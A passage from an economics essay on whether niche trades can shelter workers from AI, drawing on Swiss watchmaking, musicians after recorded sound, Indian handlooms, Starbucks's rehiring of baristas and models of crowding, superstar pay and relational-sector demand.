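Some Swiss firms recovered by adopting quartz. The Swatch, a plastic quartz watch launched in 1983, had 51 parts instead of the usual 91 and sold as a fashion accessory. Others sold mechanical watches to people who did not need them to tell the time. Jean-Claude Biver and Jacques Piguet bought the dormant brand Blancpain in 1981 for 22,000 Swiss francs and promised that it would never make a quartz watch. Biver quoted a retailer who told customers that "a lord doesn't need the exact time". Blancpain's sales reached nearly 9 million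 francs in 1985 and 56 million in 1991.

*Mechanisms of Technology Re-Emergence and Identity Change in a Mature Field* (Raffaelli, 2013) traces this change through 700 adverts by Swiss watch companies. Only 8% of the 1984 adverts explicitly offered a mechanical watch, compared with 78% in 2006. Before 1983, companies mainly advertised what their watches could do, and only 5% of adverts mentioned when the company was founded. After 1990, claims about status became much more common, and 28% of adverts mentioned the founding. Adverts show what companies thought would sell, not why people bought, but prices are consistent with this change. In 2008 the average exported mechanical watch cost $2,612 and the average quartz one $211, although the quartz watch kept better time.

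The Federation of the Swiss Watch Industry's *Swiss watch exports* (2025) gives more recent figures. The average prices in the table are calculated from these figures and exclude the retailer's margin.

| Swiss wristwatch exports | 2018 | 2024 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mechanical: number | 7.5 million | 5.4 million | −29% |
| Mechanical: value | CHF 16.3 billion | CHF 21.2 billion | +30% |
| Mechanical: average price | CHF 2,170 | CHF 3,950 | +82% |
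| Electronic: number | 16.2 million | 10.0 million | −39% |
| Electronic: value | CHF 3.6 billion | CHF 3.6 billion | −1% |
| Electronic: average price | CHF 220 | CHF 360 | +62% |

Mechanical watches made up 35% of Switzerland's wristwatch exports by volume in 2024 and 86% by value. The niche is getting both richer and smaller. Swissinfo's *High-end boom masks Swiss watch industry polarisation* cites a 2026 report in which the consultancy LuxeConsult found that 1.3% of watches by volume accounted for 75% of the market's growth in value. Biver's newest company will make about 100 watches this year, priced at up to CHF 500,000.

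Jobs took much longer to recover than sales. The workforce stayed at around 33,000 from the mid-1980s until 1998, according to the Federation of the Swiss Watch Industry (2005), and reached 40,000 in 2001. By September 2025 it was 64,807 (Swissinfo, *Swiss watch industry records first job decline since Covid*). That is 72% of the 1970 figure, though the two counts may not cover exactly the same firms. A worker who lost her job at 45 in 1980 would have been 63 when hiring picked up.

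Few of the jobs that came back were in small workshops. Watchmaking in the Jura mountains began with farming families who made parts at home in winter, but by the mid-2000s only 498 home workers remained, about one in eighty of the workforce. Nicolas Hayek, the consultant who took charge of the group that made the Swatch, moved production from thousands of semi-independent workshops into a few automated plants. Even Omega, one of the group's most prestigious brands, had to use movements made there. The number of watch firms fell from 1,600 in 1970 to about 570. Much of what buyers pay for is therefore a mechanical watch with a famous name rather than hours of handwork.

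Swiss watch workers earn a living, but the typical watch worker earns less than the typical Swiss worker. *Travailler en Valais 2024* (2024), a pay guide from the trade union Unia, describes a raise of CHF 89 a month as 1.6% of the watch industry's median pay, which implies a median of about CHF 5,560 a month. The median for all Swiss workers in 2024 was CHF 7,024, according to the Swiss Federal Statistical Office's *En 2024, le salaire médian s'est élevé à 7024 francs bruts* (2025). Part of the gap may come from how each figure treats the thirteenth month's salary that watch firms pay at year-end. But the industry also paid less than the Swiss median in 2016, when Swissinfo put the difference at CHF 1,000 a month.

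These figures allow a rough estimate of labour's share of a watch's price. If all 64,807 employees earned the median for thirteen months, the payroll would be about CHF 4.7 billion. Exports in 2025 were worth CHF 25.6 billion, according to the Federation of the Swiss Watch Industry's *Swiss watch exports in 2025*, so pay would be a little under a fifth of that. The true share is higher, because managers earn more than the median and firms also buy from suppliers outside the industry, but it could easily be below the 30% that Albrecht assumed for goods such as live performance in his lowest bound on labour's share. Much of the rest goes to gold, advertising and profit.

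The industry also had a lot of help. In the early 1980s, Swiss banks kept the two largest groups in business with emergency credit until the groups merged. Today a state-backed scheme supports workers on short hours, though some suppliers have nearly used up their entitlement and others have already cut staff, according to the Federation of the Swiss Watch Industry's *Swiss watch exports in the first half of 2026*. The federation's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) describes lobbying over American tariffs, which briefly included a 39% surcharge on Swiss goods, and campaigns to protect the "Swiss made" label. In one year the federation got over 1.3 million online adverts for fake watches removed and took part in seizures of about 222,000 items. A label that people can fake needs this kind of policing, which a freelance illustrator has no federation to provide.

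### Musicians after recording and sound film

Recording let people hear the best performers cheaply at any hour. Sound film brought recorded music to cinemas, which had paid musicians to accompany silent films. Within a few years of the release of *The Jazz Singer* in 1927, about 22,000 American theatre musicians had lost their jobs, while film studios had hired only a few hundred to record soundtracks. The Music Defense League spent hundreds of thousands of dollars on a campaign against "canned music", but cinemas did not bring the musicians back.

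In the Economic Innovation Group's *AI and the Economics of the Human Touch*, the economist Adam Ozimek concludes from the history of music that demand for some human work persists even when a machine can do all of it. The player piano, invented in 1895, needed no pianist, yet hotels and bars still hire pianists and hardly anyone uses a player piano. Terrible bands still get paid to play in bars, although their audiences could hear the greatest recordings ever made almost for free. More than 200,000 Americans work as musicians or composers, more than at any time since 1850.

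However, the American population has grown faster than the number of musicians. One reader replied to Ozimek that the population is over four and a half times as large as in 1900, while the number of musicians is two and a half times as large. That works out at about one musician for every 950 people in 1900 and one for every 1,700 today. The real fall in musicians per person may be smaller, because the 1900 census counted music teachers together with musicians.

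The number of musicians shows that the trade has survived. The number per head is a better guide to how many people displaced from other work could join it, and it fell by nearly half while Americans became several times richer. What matters for the labour share is

share of income spent on musicians = musicians per head × (a musician's pay ÷ average income per head)

If musicians' pay has kept pace with average income, the share has also fallen by nearly half. For the share to have stayed at its 1900 level, musicians' pay relative to everyone else's would have to be 1.8 times what it was then.

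Many musicians today do not earn a full living from music. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics publishes only an hourly wage for them because so many work part-time or irregularly. A pianist who earns $40 an hour for ten paid hours a week makes about $20,000 a year, half the living wage used earlier.

Cinema pianists and bar pianists had much the same skills, but cinema audiences came for the film, and a recording accompanied it just as well. A bar pianist is part of the reason people go out. Ozimek accepts that lower cost or higher quality can outweigh the human touch, and gives cinema musicians and furniture makers as examples. The Montreal translator's work on staff handbooks is more like the cinema pianist's, since employees read the handbooks to find out about holiday pay, not to enjoy the translation.

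Ozimek extends the argument to waiters. In 2013 the restaurant chain Chili's introduced tablets that take orders and payments, yet the United States still has 1.9 million waiters, only slightly fewer than at the peak. More expensive restaurants are less likely to use tablets, which suggests that richer customers want more service. His evidence on travel agents is weaker, because although 67,500 of them remain despite online booking, there were more than 100,000 in 2000.

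Some musicians also survived the spread of recorded music because somebody other than the audience was paying them. After musicians went on strike against the record companies in 1942, the companies agreed to pay royalties into a fund for free live concerts. Many orchestras depend on donors as well as ticket sales.

### Indian handlooms

Britain exported about two billion yards of cloth a year to India between 1885 and 1894. *'Deindustrialization' Revisited* (1991), a history of weavers in India's Central Provinces, describes a long dispute about how British imports affected handloom weaving. One side holds that they destroyed it. The other holds that weavers survived, and perhaps became better off, by buying cheap machine-made yarn, moving to more valuable cloth and adopting new equipment.

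Cheap yarn helped weavers but hurt spinners. In one district in the late 1860s, English yarn cost a quarter as much as local yarn and had replaced it in all but the finest cloth. AI may likewise cut costs for people who buy generic work as an input, such as a novelist who needs posters for her readings.

Early censuses made the weavers look more secure than they were by treating caste as occupation. A member of the Koshti weaving caste who had given up his loom still counted as a weaver. The census counted 102,735 Koshtis in 1872 and 129,559 in 1881, and the census commissioner took such figures as evidence that weavers were holding their own. A survey today could make a similar mistake by counting everyone who calls herself an illustrator, whether or not she has commissions.

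Finer work seems to have given weavers some protection. During the famines of the 1890s, the population of the Central Provinces fell by 8.3%, but the number of Koshtis, a caste known for fine and silk-bordered cloth, fell by only 3.7%. Four lower castes that wove coarser cloth shrank by between 8.5% and 20%. The type of cloth may not explain all of the difference, since the castes also differed in wealth and in where they lived.

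Colonial policy mostly worked against the weavers. In 1866, the British government had an official examine Indian handloom cloth to find out which kinds British factories could profitably supply. But the abolition of import duties between 1879 and 1882 helped weavers by bringing in more foreign yarn, though it hurt spinners.

After independence, India protected its handloom industry. A 1985 law reserved certain kinds of cloth for handlooms, and government schemes supply yarn and help sell the finished cloth. Even so, the number of handloom workers counted in national censuses fell from about 6.6 million in 1995–96 to 4.3 million in 2009–10 and 3.5 million in 2019–20. In the 2019–20 census, about two-thirds of weaver households earned less than 5,000 rupees a month, or roughly $70 at the time.

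Indian handloom weaving employs 3.5 million people, over fifty times as many as Swiss watchmaking. Yet most of their households are very poor, as British weavers were in 1830, when their numbers were still at a peak. Most handloom workers are women, and for many, weaving at home may still be the best work available. Protection has probably slowed the loss of jobs, but reserving a kind of cloth for handlooms does not make buyers willing to pay more for it, particularly when power-loom owners copy the designs and ignore the law.

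### Districts of small firms with flexible machines

Small producers can also survive by using machines themselves. In *The Second Industrial Divide* (1984), Michael Piore and Charles Sabel argued that mass production was never the only efficient way to organise industry. Sabel and the historian Jonathan Zeitlin made a similar case from the history of towns such as Lyon, Sheffield and Solingen, where many small firms divided the stages of production among themselves. These firms used skilled workers and adaptable machines to make a changing range of goods, a system known as flexible specialisation.

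Lyon's silk weavers wove on Jacquard looms, which used punched cards to control the pattern, so they could weave a new pattern by changing the cards instead of the loom. In Prato, near Florence, small workshops replaced large wool mills after the Second World War, and brokers assembled a different chain of workshops for each season's fabrics.

Small firms have an advantage when they can change products more cheaply than large ones. Suppose a new pattern costs a large mill $10,000 to set up and a small workshop $200. To win an order of 1,000 yards, the mill's running costs must be $9.80 a yard lower than the workshop's. For an order of 100,000 yards, they need to be only about 10 cents a yard lower. Small firms therefore do best when buyers want variety, as Britain's weavers of fancy cloth did.

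Successful districts also had institutions that no single workshop could afford. Local schools trained workers. Towns, unions or trade associations helped with credit or agreed minimum rates. Where this worked, firms had more reason to compete on design instead of cutting wages.

The districts have had mixed fortunes since 1984. Prato has lost more than half of its textile jobs to cheaper foreign producers and changing fashions. Thousands of Chinese-owned workshops there now sew inexpensive clothes, and many impose long hours and low pay. A district can also remain the centre of its industry while most of its independent firms disappear. In the eyewear district of Belluno, in northern Italy, a workshop called Luxottica grew into the world's largest eyewear company and came to dominate its neighbours. In the Swiss Jura, Hayek's group absorbed much of the work that small suppliers used to do.

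AI is more flexible than any loom, because switching to a new job may take only a new prompt. That should let a two-person design studio accept orders that would once have needed a department. But a clothing company could not replace Prato's workshops by buying one loom, whereas the studio's client can often use the same AI model as the studio. The workshops were also selling a finished fabric that took many skilled workers to make. A small firm that uses AI to coordinate surveying, building and repairs is more like those workshops than one that uses it to write brochures.

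### The trades that left few survivors

All four cases are trades that people still practise. Choosing them for that reason creates survivorship bias, the mistake of judging the chances of success from successes alone. Surviving trades such as watchmaking and piano playing are easier to notice than those that have disappeared, such as the lamplighting, ice harvesting and telegraph operating mentioned in Works in Progress.

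The next table adds some trades that nearly vanished. The figures for spinners, the ice trade and theatre musicians are rough estimates, and many of the spinners worked part-time.

| Trade | Workers before | Workers after | Share remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| British hand spinning | about 1 million, mid-1700s | almost none by the mid-1800s | about 0% |
| British cotton handloom weaving | 240,000 in 1820 | 3,000 in 1862 | 1% |
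| American natural ice trade | 90,000, late 1800s | almost none by the mid-1900s | about 0% |
| Accompanying silent films in the US | 22,000, late 1920s | almost none by the mid-1930s | about 0% |
| Swiss watchmaking | 90,000 in 1970 | 64,807 in 2025 | 72% |

Together these trades once employed about 1.44 million people and now employ roughly 68,000, or 5% as many. Nearly all of the remaining jobs are in watchmaking, and without it the figure is about 0.2%. The American ice trade was as large at its peak as Swiss watchmaking was in 1970, so nobody in 1900 could have predicted from size which of the two would last.

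The estimate depends heavily on the choice of trades. Replacing silent-film accompanists in the table with all American musicians since 1900 would raise the share remaining to about 18%. Adding India's handloom workers since 1995 to the original list would raise it to 45%, but most of the extra survivors would belong to households that earn very little. A proper estimate would follow every hand trade listed in a census taken before anyone knew which ones would survive, and would also record pay.

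The figures measure how often people could stay in their trade after a machine had matched its basic product, because that is what niche specialisation is meant to make possible. Workers whose trade vanished may still have found other jobs. Refrigeration created jobs making and repairing refrigerators, and many children of handloom weavers went into factories.

### Whether households were simply too poor

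Imas thinks the decline of artisans is weaker evidence about future demand than it seems. In his account, machine-made shirts and chairs replaced handmade ones because they met basic needs at a tiny fraction of the old cost, and most households were too poor to care who had made them. If he is right, extrapolating from the nineteenth century would underestimate how much human work people will want as they grow richer.

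His point about tight budgets is sound. Suppose a woman works 2,000 hours a year, and somebody on the same wage takes 20 hours to make a shirt by hand. However rich the country becomes, the shirt will cost her 20 hours' pay. But if growth cuts the cost of machine-made necessities from 1,500 hours of her pay a year to 300, she can afford up to 85 such shirts a year instead of 25.

She may not spend it that way. Watches partly support Imas's argument, because people still spend billions of francs a year on mechanical ones even though accurate timekeeping is now almost free. But the number of mechanical watches exported fell by 29% in six years, so the growth came from fewer, more expensive purchases. Clothes fit his argument less well. They made up about 14% of American household spending in 1901 and make up around 3% now. Many families could afford a few handmade garments a year, yet nearly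 everything they wear comes from factories.

Spending records could test his explanation more directly if they showed who made each item and how. Researchers could compare households that win a lottery or inherit money with similar households that do not. If people bought factory goods mainly because their budgets were tight, the households that received money should start spending a larger share of their budgets on handmade goods and personal services.

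A windfall raises a household's income without changing the range of products in the shops. Over a century, new products also compete for the extra money, and that competition is central to the economist Philip Trammell's argument from history. Testing for this effect requires long records from countries that grew rich quickly. South Korea went from poverty to wealth within a working lifetime, so its records might show whether tailors, potters and musicians lost customers when factory goods and recordings arrived and regained them as incomes rose.

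Imas's explanation predicts a fall followed by a recovery. Employment in Swiss watchmaking roughly followed that pattern, although much of the work moved into factories during that time. For American musicians, comparing 1900 with today shows only that any recovery per head is far from complete. Figures for each decade in between would show whether a recovery has begun.

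## Entry and imitation: who keeps a niche's earnings

Indian handloom weaving employs millions of people and pays most of them very little, so a trade can survive without giving its workers a living. A niche that pays well today can end up the same way. If translating patents pays twice as much as translating staff handbooks, handbook translators have good reason to learn about patents. They will keep switching until the extra pay no longer justifies the effort of learning.

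### A price above cost, but no profit

The economist Edward Chamberlin described this kind of market in 1933 and named it monopolistic competition. Each seller has a monopoly on her own version of a product, but most buyers would accept a rival's version at the right price, and new rivals can enter the market at any time.

The potter who charges $60 for a mug is in this position. Suppose each mug costs her $30 in clay, firing and time, with her time valued at what another job would pay. Her workshop costs $30,000 a year however many mugs she makes. Some customers love her glaze, so she can charge well over $30 without losing them. If she sells 2,000 mugs a year, she takes in $60,000 more than they cost to make, leaving a profit of $30,000 after paying for the workshop.

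Other potters notice and open workshops nearby. They don't copy her glaze, and she still gets $60 a mug, but some of her customers prefer their work. Once her sales fall to 1,000 mugs, her profit is gone. She still charges twice what it costs her to make one more mug, and each hour at the wheel pays as well as another job would, but her distinctive style no longer earns her anything extra.

### When the number of specialists doubles

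The earlier example of eighty translators who retrain in medical-device translation assumed that clients would spend the same amount whatever the price. Their actual spending would depend on the price elasticity of demand, which is roughly the percentage by which purchases rise when the price falls by 1%.

Suppose the workers in a niche each earn $50,000. Their number then doubles, and each produces as much as before. Unless demand has grown, buyers will take twice as much work only if it gets cheaper. If the elasticity e is the same at every price, and demand at any given price has grown by a factor g, each worker now earns

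$50,000 × (2/g)^(−1/e)

| Price elasticity | Demand unchanged | Demand up by half | Demand doubled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | $31,500 | $41,300 | $50,000 |
| 1 | $25,000 | $37,500 | $50,000 |
| 0.7 | $18,600 | $33,200 | $50,000 |

If the number of workers in a niche doubles while demand is unchanged, an elasticity of 1.5 means buyers spend 26% more in total, but each worker earns less because twice as many share the money. At 0.7, buyers spend 26% less. Makers of medical devices are probably closer to the lower figure, because they have to translate the documents that regulators require and have little use for more. A print collector is more responsive to price and might buy three prints instead of one if the price fell. Crowding may therefore reduce earnings most in niches where clients can't do without the work, even though these may look the safest.

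Demand has to double to absorb twice as many workers at the same pay, whatever the elasticity of demand. That takes about ten years at 7% annual growth and 23 years at 3%, while a translator might learn the vocabulary of patents in a year or two. Early entrants can do well in the meantime. MIT Stone Center's *What makes new work different from more work?* explains that new kinds of work pay a premium because few people have the expertise, which suggests that the premium will shrink as more people acquire it.

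Newcomers stop entering a niche when they would do no better there than in their old work. If generalists earn $40,000, retraining costs nothing and the elasticity is 1.5, the number of specialists will grow by about 40%, until they also earn $40,000. If AI then cuts generalists' pay to $20,000, the number of specialists will grow to almost four times its original level, and their pay will also fall to $20,000. AI can therefore lower specialists' pay without doing any of their work.

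AI can also make a niche easier to enter by taking over its expert tasks. Autor and Thompson (2026), in *Beyond Job Displacement*, give the example of inventory clerks, whose wages fell after computers made their work simpler. A specialist whose rare knowledge ends up in an AI tool is in the same position.

### What rivals can't easily copy

In 1980 the business scholar Michael Porter recommended a "focus strategy" to firms that can't beat large competitors across a whole market. The firm serves a narrow group of buyers better, or more cheaply, than companies that sell to everyone. This works because a company with many kinds of customer has to compromise. For example, an accountant who works only for dentists can meet their needs more exactly than standard accounting software, which suits most small businesses tolerably well.

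Porter also warned that the strategy can fail if the standard product becomes so cheap that dentists put up with its faults, or if a rival specialises even further and works only for orthodontists. AI makes the first failure more likely, and it also weakens the reason for the strategy. A general-purpose model can adapt to a dentist's accounts when asked, so its maker has to compromise much less than the seller of standard software did.

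Whether a focused firm keeps its earnings depends on what it has that others lack. The management scholar Jay Barney argued in 1991 that an asset gives a lasting advantage only if it is valuable, rare and hard to copy, and if rivals can't use something else instead. This test is now known as the resource-based view. Barney had argued earlier that a firm gains nothing from buying such an asset at its full worth. A café at a station entrance may earn $50,000 a year more than one around the corner, but when the lease ends, the landlord can raise the rent by nearly that much.

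The table applies the test to six things that a small firm might rely on, assuming that each is valuable to customers.

| Asset | Rare? | Hard to copy? | Who else may take the earnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI tools | No, rivals can subscribe too | No | The AI company, by raising its fee |
| Customer relationships | Yes | Yes, if they took years to build | The employee whom the customers trust |
| Private data | Sometimes | Until a model does as well without it | The client, if the client owns the data |
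| Location | Yes | Yes | The landlord |
| Licence | Only if few people hold one | While the law lasts | Whoever sells or issues licences |
| Brand | Yes, once buyers ask for it by name | Usually | Counterfeiters |

AI tools do worst on this test, although a firm that uses them cleverly may stay ahead for a while. Customer relationships do best for people who work alone, because they have no employees who could leave and take customers with them. The Montreal translator's relationship with her novelist passes every part of the test, but it can earn her only what one novelist's translations pay.

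### Whether firms that adopt AI keep the gains

If AI tools are easy to copy, firms that adopt them should not stay more profitable for long. *AI and the Economy* (2026) argues that early adopters gain first, and then competition and falling costs spread the gains more widely. For freelancers, the early advantage may be very short, as in Hasan's adoption bind, where prices fell once everybody used AI.

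Large companies have kept more. *AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms* (2026) scores large American companies in the S&P 500 index from 1 to 5 on how far they have adopted AI. Outside the technology industry, companies that scored 2 or 3 had profit margins two to three percentage points lower than companies with little or no AI, while those that scored 5 had margins 12.6 points higher. In the technology industry, companies that scored 5 led by only about five points, possibly because competition and heavy spending on AI used up some of the gain.

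One reading is that AI costs money before it makes any. A company in the S&P 500 can afford a few years of lower profits, but a design studio with three months' savings can't. The paper also raises the possibility that companies outside technology adopt AI more aggressively when they expect to gain the most from it. In that case, a typical company that copied them would gain less than 12.6 points.

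Small firms can become more productive without becoming more profitable. *AI Innovation and Firm Performance in the Medical Device Industry* (2026) links joint AI research to new AI devices, and those devices to higher output per worker, both in the whole sample and among small firms. It finds higher profit margins for large firms but not for small ones. The paper suggests that large firms may be better able to charge for a distinctive AI product.

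Competition could produce this result. Suppose a small firm makes a device for $1,000 and sells it to hospitals for $1,100. AI cuts the cost to $900, but rivals make the same saving, and competition lowers the price to $1,000. The firm still earns $100 a device, and hospitals pay $100 less. Alternatively, the sample may have held too few small firms to detect a gain in profits.

Employees can also take a share of a niche's earnings. *Understanding Interfirm AI Talent Flow Networks through Online Professional Profiles* (2026) cites research in which firms that invested more in AI grew faster, with the gains concentrated among large firms that were already ahead. But it also points to a fast-growing wage premium for AI skills, and to know-how that moves between firms when staff change jobs. A ten-person company that trains an employee to use AI well may have to pay her more or lose her to a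 larger rival.

The evidence therefore favours large firms so far, though much of it concerns companies that build AI products or employ AI specialists. It is weak evidence about a two-person studio that pays for an AI subscription.

### Starbucks and the return of the barista

A firm could instead compete by adding people. Imas opens his essay with a favourite example, the coffee chain Starbucks. He reasons that because coffee is so standardised and easy to mechanise, Starbucks should have been among the first companies to do without staff. But in April 2025 its chief executive, Brian Niccol, told investors that the company had been cutting labour in the hope that equipment would make up for it. He said this "wasn't an accurate assumption", according to Allwork.Space (2025). Entrepreneur's *Starbucks Is Hiring In-Store Human Workers After Replacing People With Machines* reports that Starbucks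 set out to hire more baristas at thousands of shops. The company also brought back ceramic cups, comfortable seats and handwritten notes to customers.

On Starbucks' *Q3 2026 Earnings Call* (2026), Niccol attributed sales growth to better staffing, routines and coaching, and said the results proved that human connection and good service win customers.

Starbucks' accounts show that sales recovered well before profits did. The table gives North American results for the fiscal year that ended in September 2026. The first two rows come from Starbucks' *Q1 Comparable Store Sales Accelerate to 4% Globally and in the U.S* and Starbucks (2026), the third from the earnings call, and the last from Fast Casual's *Starbucks closes fiscal 2026 with 7.9% North America comp gain* (2026). Comparable sales cover only company-run shops open for at least 13 months.

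| Quarter | Comparable sales, change on a year earlier | Operating margin, change on a year earlier |
|---|---|---|
| October–December 2025 | +4% | −4.8 points, to 11.9% |
| January–March 2026 | +7.1% | −1.7 points, to 9.9% |
| April–June 2026 | +8.1% | about +2.8 points |
| July–September 2026 | +7.9% | +7.8 points, to 12.3% |

In the first two quarters, Starbucks listed labour spending first among the reasons for its lower margins, ahead of tariffs and high coffee prices. Without tariff refunds, the margin would have risen only a little over one percentage point in the third quarter. The fourth-quarter jump looks dramatic because the company had spent heavily on closing shops a year earlier. The margin for the same quarter two years earlier was 18.7%, according to Starbucks' *Company Delivers Global Comparable Store Sales Growth* (2025).

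Starbucks's company-wide net income rose by 36% to $2.53 billion, according to Xinhua's *Starbucks Q4 revenue falls 4.5 pct, net income surges 408.8 pct* (2026), but that is a third less than the $3.76 billion of fiscal 2024. The 2024 figure overstates how well the strategy of running shops with fewer people worked, though. In the last quarter of that fiscal year, the number of purchases at comparable North American shops fell by 10%, and a company losing customers that fast can't expect to keep its margins.

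It is impossible to tell how much of the recovery came from adding baristas, because Starbucks changed so much else. It cut the menu by 30% and gave staff an AI assistant that helps prioritise orders, according to Fortune (2026). It also refurbished over 1,000 shops, changed its loyalty scheme and expanded delivery. To separate the effect of staffing, the company would have to publish results for shops that got extra baristas before any of the other changes.

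Closing weak shops also raises comparable sales. Suppose two shops each serve 500 people a day. If one closes and 100 of its customers move to the other, comparable sales rise by 20% while the company loses 40% of its customers. Starbucks closed 584 North American shops in September 2025, equal to about 5% of the shops it ran there itself. Even if every customer had moved to another Starbucks, the closures would not explain the whole 7.9% rise a year later. *4 operations moves behind Starbucks' 2027 growth plan* (Cansler, 2026) reports that sales were also rising at over 80% of its North American shops by then, up from less than half of them the year before. Something had clearly improved, and better service is a plausible part of it.

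Starbucks is still pursuing automation. Cansler describes plans to test AI that helps baristas enter drive-through orders while they talk to customers, along with a new espresso machine. The company seems to want machines to do more of the work that customers don't notice.

Baristas have gained work, but it is less clear that they have gained much pay. More than 1,000 unionised baristas went on strike in November 2025, partly for more staff on each shift and enough hours to qualify for benefits. A new bonus pays up to $300 a quarter, or about $1.15 an hour for someone working 20 hours a week.

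Rivals can copy much of what Starbucks does. On the earnings call, an analyst said that "everybody has Refreshers", the fruit drinks Starbucks counts as a success. Niccol replied that Starbucks had been the original and that its craft and customisation set it apart. Friendly service is no harder to copy, and the owner of a small café can learn her customers' names without a national programme. Few rivals have Starbucks's brand or its thousands of locations, so its results are weak evidence that a small café could profit from hospitality alone.

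### Stars within a niche

Even if a niche stays profitable, a few people may earn most of the money. The economist Sherwin Rosen explained in 1981 how small differences in talent can lead to enormous differences in pay. This requires that buyers prefer one excellent performance to several mediocre ones, and that the best performers can serve many more customers at little extra cost, as singers can through recordings.

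AI could concentrate a niche's earnings among its best specialists. Suppose 1,000 clients each pay $5,000 a year to one of 100 consultants, and each consultant has time for ten clients. Every consultant earns $50,000, because even the best have to turn people away. If AI takes over enough routine work for each consultant to serve fifty clients, and clients agree on who is best, the top twenty can serve everyone. They earn $250,000 each and the other eighty earn nothing, although average pay is still $50,000. The eighty could win some clients back by charging less, which would also limit what the top twenty could charge.

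This is less likely where clients' tastes differ, since they will not all choose the same twenty consultants. It is also less likely where the work requires the specialist's own time and presence. A hairdresser can use AI to manage her bookings, but she can still cut only one person's hair at a time.

### Work that people would do for less

Many niches recommended as refuges from AI, such as pottery, music and illustration, are also things people do for pleasure. A woman who could earn $50,000 in an office might happily make pots for $30,000. If enough people feel this way, newcomers will keep arriving until pottery pays $30,000. In the crowding example, with an elasticity of 1.5, the number of potters would more than double. Some competitors need no pay because they have a pension, a rich spouse or shares in AI companies.

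A compensating differential is extra pay that makes up for a job's unpleasantness, or a pay cut that people accept for its pleasures. Acemoglu and Restrepo (2025) distinguish it from a rent, which is pay beyond what such conditions or special skills would explain. New entrants can compete away a rent more easily than extra pay for unpleasant work, because they will also want to be paid extra for doing that work. A specialist in cleaning up after house fires may therefore keep her income longer than a specialist in wedding portraits, even if the two jobs are equally hard to learn.

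AI may also take away some of the pleasure. Gans (2026), in *Replaceable but Employed*, models workers who care about producing something useful and about the difference they personally make. Once a machine can do the task, even if nobody uses it, the result is as useful as before but depends less on the worker.

Suppose a writer who describes paintings for a museum's blind visitors could earn $50,000 a year in a dull job. She accepts $40,000 from the museum because she values the usefulness of the work at $4,000 a year and the difference she makes at $6,000. A developer invents a machine that can do the job at a cost of $43,000 a year. The museum would not have replaced her at $40,000. But if the machine's existence eliminates the full $6,000, she now wants $46,000 to stay, and the developer can win the job by charging just under that.

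She is no worse off, since the dull job pays her $50,000. The museum pays nearly $6,000 more than before, and the developer keeps almost $3,000 of that as profit. The remaining $3,000 is a net loss, because the machine costs that much more to run than the museum used to pay her. An invention can therefore make money while leaving people worse off overall.

If a contract had fixed her pay at $43,000, she would have borne part of the loss. She had been earning $3,000 more than she needed to stay, so she would have accepted losing satisfaction worth that much before she quit. Gans also finds that developers have an extra reason to automate meaningful work, since they can charge for the meaning their invention removes. They may even automate such work instead of a task that pays better.

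The model doesn't show how large these losses are. The game designers in Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment took less pride in their work after watching the AI, which fits the idea, though they may simply have felt that they had borrowed from the AI. The loss should be smaller where customers want work by a particular person. Even if a machine makes perfect mugs, a potter still makes a difference to people who want one of hers, so she and her rivals may go on accepting low pay for the work.

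## How much of the economy human-made goods could hold

Newcomers lower the pay in a niche only when demand grows more slowly than their numbers. Imas argues that AI will increase demand by making people richer, because richer people buy more human work. If he is right, the potters and translators who move into niches will find far more customers than those niches have today.

### Imas's argument

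Imas gives the name "relational sector" to the part of the economy where the person who provides a good or service is part of its value. It includes art and crafts, but also teaching, nursing, therapy, childcare and hospitality. His argument runs as follows:

1. AI makes standard goods much cheaper.
2. Cheaper goods raise people's real income, meaning what their money can buy.
3. As people get richer, they spend a growing share of their money on goods with an income elasticity above one, which means that demand for them rises faster than income.
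4. Relational goods have a high income elasticity, because people want things that others lack, and this wish is hard to satisfy completely.
5. Spending and jobs therefore move into the relational sector.

Suppose a household earns $60,000 and spends $50,000 on standard goods and $10,000 on human services. AI then cuts the price of standard goods by 80%. The household can buy the same goods for $10,000, which leaves $40,000 to spare. If it splits that money equally between standard goods and human services, human services rise from a sixth of its budget to half.

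Farming is the main precedent. About 40% of American workers farmed in 1900, and fewer than 2% do now. Machines made food cheap, but people could eat only so much of it, so spending and jobs moved to other parts of the economy.

Imas expects a second effect, Baumol's cost disease, to add to the first. A string quartet needs as many players as it did two centuries ago, so its price rises relative to goods that take ever less labour. Economists usually treat this as a problem for people who pay for quartets or schools, but Imas points out that the higher price is also income for the people who work in them.

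He says that labour's share of income may well shrink but will stay substantial, and won't fall to zero as it does in Restrepo's model. Platypus Economics' *No, the K-shaped economy isn't over* puts the American labour share at 54%, the lowest on record, and Karabarbounis's *Perspectives on the Labor Share* (2023) documents declines in other countries too. If AI did all other work, and 60% of the price of relational goods paid for human work, the relational sector would need 90% of all spending to keep labour's share at 54%. If the sector had a third of all spending, labour's share would be 20%.

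### What people buy as they get richer

For the third step, Imas relies on *Structural Change with Long-run Income and Price Effects* (Comin, Lashkari and Mestieri, 2020). The paper uses data from 39 countries since the Second World War to separate the effects of prices and incomes on the movement of work from farms to factories and then to services. Prices matter because if food gets cheaper while a haircut still takes a barber half an hour, haircuts take a larger share of spending even if nobody has more of them. Incomes matter because richer people may want more haircuts or better ones. Income effects explained over 73% of the movement of jobs between sectors that the model predicts.

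This matters to Imas because the price effect lasts only until machines can cut hair. The income effect could continue after that if customers still want a human barber.

Comin and colleagues also estimated income elasticities from American household budgets. When an average household's total spending rises by 1%, it spends about 0.4% more on food at home, 0.8% more on manufactured goods and 1.2% more on services. The pattern is similar for households above and below the median income, so it does not seem to fade as people get richer. But "services" here include rent, utilities and television subscriptions, so a family that moves to a bigger flat and subscribes to more channels spends more on services without buying anything relational.

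In *The Race Between Preferences and Technology* (2023), the economist Joachim Hubmer measured how much of each dollar spent on a product goes to pay workers all along its supply chain. Richer households spend a larger share of their money on labour-intensive products, so economic growth by itself should raise labour's share of income.

In his online supplement, the pattern holds whichever sector he leaves out, but it almost disappears when he sorts everything into just two categories, manufactured goods and services, because labour's share is about the same in both. A general move towards services therefore does little for workers as a whole. They benefit because richer people choose the more labour-intensive products within each category. Even these products are not necessarily relational. The price of a custom kitchen, for example, may cover days of drafting and bookkeeping that AI could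 take over without the customer noticing.

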